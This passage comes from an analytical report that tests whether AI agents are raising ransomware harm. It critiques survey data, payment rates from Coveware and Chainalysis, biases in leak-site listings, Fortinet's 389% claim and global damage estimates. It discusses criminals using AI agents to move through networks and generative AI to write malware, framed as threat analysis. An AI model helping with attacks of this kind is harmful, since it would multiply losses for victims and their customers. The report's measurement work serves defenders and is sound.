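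The results for France add to the doubt. Respondents there said attackers had used AI in only 1% of attacks, compared with 40% across all nine countries. Ransomware groups work across borders, so the gap probably reflects differences in how people understood or answered the question. Every French respondent also reported several successful ransomware attacks in the past year, and 51% reported several in the same week. Some probably counted incidents that an investigator would not call successful ransomware attacks.

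Other security companies asked different questions and got different results. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective, which is even harder for a victim to judge. Securin (2026) analysed 7,061 confirmed victims of 117 groups in 2025 and found only a small number of campaigns in which AI was critical to carrying out the attack. This finding is more relevant here, but Securin's announcement gives no exact count and the data end before the Aurora intrusions.

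Incident responders could measure more directly how often agents replace human operators by recording, in every ransomware case, whether a person or an agent carried out the lateral movement. Sophos's review of its customer cases comes closest so far, but it covered only cases already tagged for AI, so it can't show the share of all attacks in which an agent did this work.

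## What victim counts, payments and losses show

If agents were doing operators' work on a large scale, overall ransomware totals should eventually change. In 2025 the number of publicly named victims rose by about half. AI was critical in only a few known campaigns that year, so the rise must have had mostly other causes. But it gives some idea of what happens to criminals' revenue when the number of victims grows.

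### Many more victims, about the same revenue

*Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, recorded nearly 8,000 leak-site listings in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. But the ransom payments Chainalysis traced fell from $892 million in 2024 to about $820 million in 2025, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

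The apparent 8% fall in payments may disappear, because Chainalysis raises its totals as it links more payments to criminals. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, almost the same as its first estimate for 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the 2025 total will probably approach or pass $900 million. So revenue was roughly flat, but revenue per named victim fell from about $170,000 to between $100,000 and $115,000.

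This is partly because criminals moved towards smaller victims. Sadayappan and colleagues found that organisations with fewer than 200 employees made up a growing share of leak-site posts. In chats from spring 2024, a member of Black Basta had already suggested that attacks on small companies would work better than attacks on "normal networks". More groups were also sharing much the same revenue, since a record number of leak sites named at least one victim in 2025.

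Poddar reports that the price of access to a victim fell 69% over the same period, from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. If access were the scarce input, a boom in attacks should have raised its price. The fall fits the view that groups have access to more victims than their people can attack. But the price may also have fallen because brokers are selling access to smaller companies, or because buyers are paying less for access that earns them less in ransoms.

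There is little sign of another jump in early 2026. Proxyrack's *Global Cybercrime Report 2026* (2026) says trackers showed first-quarter activity holding at the 2025 level. This is weak evidence, because Proxyrack sells internet services and was summarising other companies' counts. The first quarter also came before the best-documented attacks with agents, such as Aurora's.

### Who still pays, and how much

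The most detailed payment figures come from Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims and is owned by the backup company Veeam. Its *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of victims paid in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record. The figure covers only the firm's own cases, which are not a representative sample, and the firm generally advises victims not to pay.

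Chainalysis also publishes a payment rate, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports its figures going back to 2022. The two series move in the same direction but have little else in common.

| Year | Coveware | Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40.5% | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 37.3% | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 30.3% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | 24.0% | 28.8% |

Coveware's payment rate fell gradually, while Chainalysis's fell by more than half in one year. In the same year, the median payment in Chainalysis's data rose by 368% to nearly $60,000, so it must have been about $13,000 before. If many very small payments dropped out of the data, the payment rate would fall and the median would rise, but the total would barely change. Small victims may have stopped paying, or Chainalysis may have changed what it counts.

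Survey answers show no such collapse. In Sophos's *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of the organisations whose data was encrypted had paid, close to the four-year average of 50%. Part of the decline in Coveware's cases therefore probably comes from the spread of data-only extortion, where the payment rate was 15% in the second quarter of 2026. But this can't explain the whole gap between Coveware's and Sophos's figures. Encryption or other disruption occurred in 42% of Coveware's cases that quarter. If the other 58% were all data-only, the overall payment rate of 19% implies that about a quarter of the disrupted victims paid, roughly half the rate Sophos found.

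Payment sizes vary much more than the payment rate. This table combines figures from SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* and Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) and *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The payment sizes for the second and fourth quarters of 2025 follow from the percentage changes Coveware reported. The last column multiplies the payment rate by the average payment.

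| Quarter | Payment rate | Average payment | Median payment | Average ransom per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 26% | about $1.1m | about $400,000 | $290,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $377,000 | $140,000 | $87,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | about $590,000 | about $325,000 | $118,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | $680,000 | $301,000 | $156,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1.88m | $150,000 | $357,000 |

Criminals earned the most per case in the quarter when the smallest share of victims paid, because a few payments were very large. Coveware attributes the jump mainly to Silent Ransom, a data-theft group that targeted well-known law firms. Its members phone employees while posing as IT support, and some have walked into law offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. The biggest rise in payments in these figures therefore came mainly from some of the most labour-intensive attacks. An AI agent might make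 the phone calls, but a person would still have to visit the offices.

Attackers working alone or in very small groups accounted for 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13% in the first. This change looks more like the effect of a labour-saving tool, but Coveware doesn't attribute it to AI. The police action and quarrels that broke up several large groups would also have left more people working alone.

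### What leak sites leave out and wrongly include

Ransomware groups' leak sites typically list only victims who refuse to negotiate or break off talks. Listings can therefore rise because fewer victims pay, even if criminals attack no more organisations than before.

The size of this effect depends heavily on which payment rate is right. Suppose that groups list every victim who refuses to pay and none who pays. On Coveware's figures, the share refusing rose from about 70% in 2024 to 76% in 2025, which would add 9% to the listings even if the number of victims stayed the same. A 50% rise in listings would then mean about 38% more victims. On Chainalysis's figures, the share refusing rose from 36% to 71%, which would nearly double the listings, so the same 50% rise would mean about 24% fewer victims.

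The second result is hard to believe because Chainalysis's rate fell so abruptly. But it shows that a record number of listings doesn't prove a record number of attacks. According to the full headline of TechNadu's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats*, attacks are even declining.

Some leak-site listings are false. Sadayappan and colleagues saw groups such as Babuk 2.0 invent victims, exaggerate their attacks and repost other groups' claims. Other listings describe real but minor attacks. FunkSec had the busiest leak site between December 2024 and January 2025, but many of its attacks seem to have been thefts from websites with little effect on the owners. According to Proxyrack, FunkSec's developers said they weren't programmers and had used generative AI to produce working malware. If so, AI helped a new group name many victims, but the listings overstate the damage.

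Leak sites also list victims of data theft alone alongside victims of encryption. Cl0p had the third-busiest site of 2025, and the vast majority of its listings involved no ransomware. GuidePoint's count attributes 461 victims to two Cl0p campaigns, according to TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds*. That equals about a sixth of the growth in Chainalysis's count. A single software flaw can change the quarterly figures substantially. ReliaQuest's *Threat Spotlight*, for example, shows Cl0p going from one listing in the third quarter of 2025 to 116 in the fourth.

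### Fortinet's 389% rise

The most dramatic figure for 2025 comes from the firewall maker Fortinet. Manila Bulletin's *The Fortinet 2026 report reveals surge in AI-enabled cybercrime* (2026) reports that Fortinet identified 7,831 confirmed ransomware victims, up 389% from about 1,600 in its previous annual report. Fortinet attributes the increase partly to criminal AI tools such as WormGPT and FraudGPT.

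No other tracker reported a rise close to this. Chainalysis and Google put the growth in listings at around 50%, and GuidePoint put it at 58%. Fortinet's total for 2025 is almost the same as Chainalysis's, so the difference in growth comes from the earlier year, when Fortinet identified less than a third of the roughly 5,300 victims implied by Chainalysis's figures. Fortinet's 2025 total of 7,831 would be a 48% rise from 5,300.

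The most likely explanation for the 389% increase is that Fortinet covered more groups or more leak sites in the second report. Fortinet compared the two reports' totals in its announcement but didn't say whether it had counted the same way for both. If it hadn't, most of the increase reflects better counting, and much less growth could be attributed to WormGPT.

Fortinet's announcement gives no evidence of how much of the remaining growth is due to AI. The company also recorded a 22% fall in attempts to guess passwords, which it likewise attributes to AI, saying that criminals now choose their targets better. Because Fortinet uses AI to explain both a rise in victims and a fall in attacks, the explanation needs independent support, such as cases in which investigators found that the attackers had used AI tools.

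### MOVEit: a thousand victims from one flaw

In 2023 Cl0p added victims with very little work on each, roughly as people fear agents will. Coveware's *Ransom monetization rates fall to record low* (2023) estimated that Cl0p's thefts through the file-transfer program MOVEit might affect more than 1,000 companies directly and ten times as many indirectly, through suppliers that used it. Cl0p had run smaller campaigns of the same kind before, so the results can be compared.

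SecurityWeek gives Coveware's estimates of how many victims paid in each campaign:

- Accellion (2021): over 25%
- GoAnywhere: about 20%
- MOVEit (2023): under 2.5%
- Cleo and Oracle E-Business Suite: almost none

MOVEit had at least ten times as many direct victims as either of the earlier campaigns, according to SC Media's *Cl0p to rake in up to $100M in MOVEit hack*. If MOVEit had 1,000 victims and Accellion had 100, at most 25 paid in the MOVEit campaign and about 25 in the Accellion campaign. On these rough numbers, Cl0p had ten times as many victims in MOVEit, but no more of them paid.

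Coveware nevertheless expected Cl0p's campaign to bring in $75 million to $100 million, because the group had sharply raised its demands and a handful of victims gave in to them. With 25 payers, that comes to $3 million to $4 million each. The average across all 1,000 victims is $75,000 to $100,000, but nearly all of them paid nothing. Having more victims helped Cl0p mainly because they included more organisations that would pay a very high price.

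This was an estimate made in July 2023, while the campaign was still going on, and nobody has confirmed it from payment records.

#### Was Cl0p too busy?

Vumetric's *Has the MOVEit hack paid off for Cl0p?* (2023) reports that Cl0p publicly announced rules for negotiation, which may be another sign of strain besides those RUSI noticed. A group with a few dozen victims can explain its terms to each of them privately, so Cl0p may have announced them publicly to save work. It may equally have done so to frighten people.

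Sorting the stolen files and working out whose data they were probably took much longer than negotiating with victims. Coveware says that only a very small percentage of victims tried to negotiate. Even if one in ten had done so, at four hours each, one person could have handled all the talks in ten weeks, so negotiation can't have been the main problem.

So the most important shortage was of victims willing to pay, and an AI negotiator would have done little about that. Better analysis of the stolen data might have helped Cl0p more. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) says the payment rate was low partly because many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken. They didn't need to ask the criminals, and they learned nothing new from a vague threat.

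The Oracle thefts of 2025 help test this explanation. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* describes them as a return to "ideal" conditions for extortion. The flaw gave Cl0p access to programs where large companies keep sensitive data, yet almost nobody paid. By then, companies had seen several of these campaigns and had less reason to believe that paying would keep their data private.

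#### How far the comparison applies to agents

Victims in general became less willing to pay throughout this period, so the growth in victim numbers can't explain the whole decline in Cl0p's payment rate. But the overall payment rate reported by Coveware fell only from 49% in 2021 to 37% in 2023, while Cl0p's fell by about 90%.

A more serious difference is that Cl0p copied files but didn't encrypt them. A company can keep working after its files are copied, and Coveware finds that business interruption is still the strongest reason to pay a ransom. An agent that took over networks and encrypted them would put its victims under much more pressure.

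Akira is a better guide to that kind of attack. In the summer of 2025 it used a flaw in SonicWall's remote-access products to carry out a record number of attacks, mostly on mid-sized companies. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes this as a low-cost approach that puts quantity before quality. Akira generally demanded smaller ransoms, but a higher than average share of its victims paid. Attacking many organisations can therefore be profitable if the attacks disable their systems.

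The groups that name the most victims don't always make the most money. GuidePoint found that Qilin named more victims than any other group in 2025 but was far from the most profitable.

### Intrusions stopped before encryption

Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the cases in Sophos's 2026 survey, up from 50% a year earlier. Defenses presumably stopped most of the other attacks before encryption, although some of those attackers may have wanted only to steal data.

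Agents might raise the 56% by working faster. As a simple model, suppose that defenders are equally likely to catch the intruder in every hour of the attack. The share of attacks that reach encryption is then:

- 0.56 ^ (new duration ÷ old duration)

If attacks took half as long, 75% would reach encryption, and if they took a tenth as long, 94% would. Even if defenders never stopped an attack, encryptions would rise by only about 80%, so speed alone can't multiply victims by five or ten. It would, however, add to the effect of having more attacks.

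Faster attacks could add even less among smaller organisations. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% for those with 3,001 to 5,000. If attackers were fast enough to succeed every time, successful attacks on the smaller group would rise by about half. Weak defences, more than attackers' speed, make small organisations easy targets now.

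Another assumption in the model is that faster attacks set off no more alarms. An agent that finishes in an hour but sets off ten times as many alarms as a slower attacker might get caught just as often, if someone is monitoring the alarms. Agents also aren't always faster than people, as the 15-hour runs on AISI's hardest range showed.

Speed would affect ransoms too. Coveware notes that victims who quickly detect and contain lateral movement tend to keep more ways to recover and a stronger position in negotiations. A victim who cuts off the intruder after three servers may have lost some data but probably still has its backups, which a faster agent might reach before being cut off.

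The share of Coveware's cases involving encryption or other disruption fell from 58% to 42% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Much of the second quarter's activity came from groups that specialise in stealing data and don't need to encrypt it. Theft was often all that a faster response could have prevented, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that defences improved.

### Losses without a ransom

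Recovering from a ransomware attack seems to cost victims roughly five to twenty times as much as criminals collect. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident, up 11% in a year. The average ransom paid per case in the Coveware table ranges from $87,000 to $357,000, counting the many victims who pay nothing. The samples differ, so the ratio is approximate.

Falling payment rates therefore reduce criminals' income without reducing damages to the same extent, and may even increase damages in the short run. In 2023 criminals attacked the casino companies Caesars and MGM within days of each other. Coveware by Veeam reports that one paid a $15 million ransom, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of downtime. The second attack shows that criminals can cause enormous losses and earn nothing. The comparison is a poor argument for paying,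 though executives still use it, because the attackers may have done more damage to one company than to the other, and the $15 million leaves out any other losses at the company that paid.

Attacks can also harm the victim's customers and suppliers. In June 2026 a group called Icarus broke into Klue, a market intelligence company, and stole sales records and pricing details belonging to many of its customers. Somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of it and the names of the affected companies. The payment therefore didn't protect those companies from extortion. A count of attacked organisations would include only Klue, even though the intrusion exposed many other companies to extortion.

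### A few large cases dominate the total

Losses are very unevenly distributed. In the British government's 2025 survey, among businesses that suffered some harm from a breach, each one's worst incident of the year cost an average of £8,260, or about $10,700. The casino's $100 million is about 9,300 times that average, though the survey covers all kinds of cyber incident, most of them much less serious than ransomware.

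Suppose there are 1,000 ransomware attacks in a year. Ten cost $100 million each, and the other 990 cost $300,000 each, the figure for a small victim in the worked example. The ten large attacks account for 77% of the damage. If agents doubled the number of small victims, the total number of victims would nearly double, but damages would rise by only 23%. Ten more large attacks would do over three times as much damage as 990 more small ones.

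Whether agents multiply damages therefore depends more on whether they make very large cases more common than on how many small firms they reach. Agents might cause more of these large cases without anyone intending it. Small organisations sometimes provide services to thousands of others, as Klue did on a modest scale, and an agent working through a long list of networks it can access may not recognise which ones belong to such organisations. Disrupting one of them could cost its customers far more than it costs the organisation itself.

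WannaCry, the extreme case, was one of the most expensive attacks on record and needed no operators. Estimates of the damage run from Marion's $4 billion to $10 billion, or 5 to 12 times the ransoms that Chainalysis traced for all of 2025.

Dollar totals also understate the harm to small victims. A $300,000 loss would barely affect a casino company but could close a family business. If agents mainly add small victims, a modest rise in total damages could still mean many more bankruptcies and lost jobs.

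### Why global estimates can't settle the question

Nobody knows the total cost of cybercrime even roughly, so tracking it can't show how much effect agents have. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a paper for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates. Existing figures ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions.

Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It consists of about $200 billion stolen from individuals, $200 billion in direct losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence.

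The business figure shows how much depends on judgement. It starts from the British survey:

- 43% of businesses had a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered harm, and the worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That gives about $726 per business.
- Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by three to cover the year's other incidents, and then by 1.4 million British businesses.
- They multiply by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to go from Britain to the world. The result is roughly $200 billion.

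Lukosiute and colleagues say plainly that the factor of three is a guess. If only a business's worst incident each year cost it anything, the estimate would be about $60 billion. If each of the roughly 20 attacks that an affected business reports each year cost as much as the worst, the estimate would be about $1.2 trillion. They think the true figure is closer to the lower one, because one bad incident probably causes most of a year's losses.

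The survey also collected costs from fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees, a category that includes some companies with over 100,000. The average might have been very different if the sample had included one of these very large companies that had suffered a major attack. The estimate also deliberately leaves out lost business and interruptions to public services, which are often the largest costs of a ransomware attack.

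The estimate for individuals is just as fragile. Lukosiute and colleagues scale up the results of an American survey of six types of crime to cover all the others. They assume that the six make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, although the table beside their calculation gives 14% for 2024. Using 14% would more than double the estimate, to about $440 billion.

Other well-known figures are less reliable. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, mostly from Americans. Lukosiute and colleagues show that scaling this up to the world gives $630 billion if victims report 10% of losses and $70 billion if they report 90%. The FBI's figures for ransomware also leave out the cost of repairing the damage. A 2018 model by RAND, a research organisation, gives estimates as high as $22.5 trillion, or about 22% of the world's output, because it applies the losses from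 unusually severe attacks to whole industries.

The often-repeated figure of $10.5 trillion for 2025 comes from Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company. Its *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) describes the figure as "compounding upward" from $3 trillion in 2015 and $6 trillion in 2021. The growth since 2021 works out to almost exactly 15% a year, which looks more like a formula than a measurement. A series built from a formula like that would rise whether or not criminals used agents.

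Ransomware is too small a part of these totals for a change in it to stand out. The $820 million in ransoms is less than 0.2% of GovAI's $500 billion. If the full harm were 20 times the ransoms, it would be about $16 billion, or 3%. Even if agents doubled that harm, the new total would still be well inside GovAI's range. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore recommend tracking more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the labour that fraud operations use.
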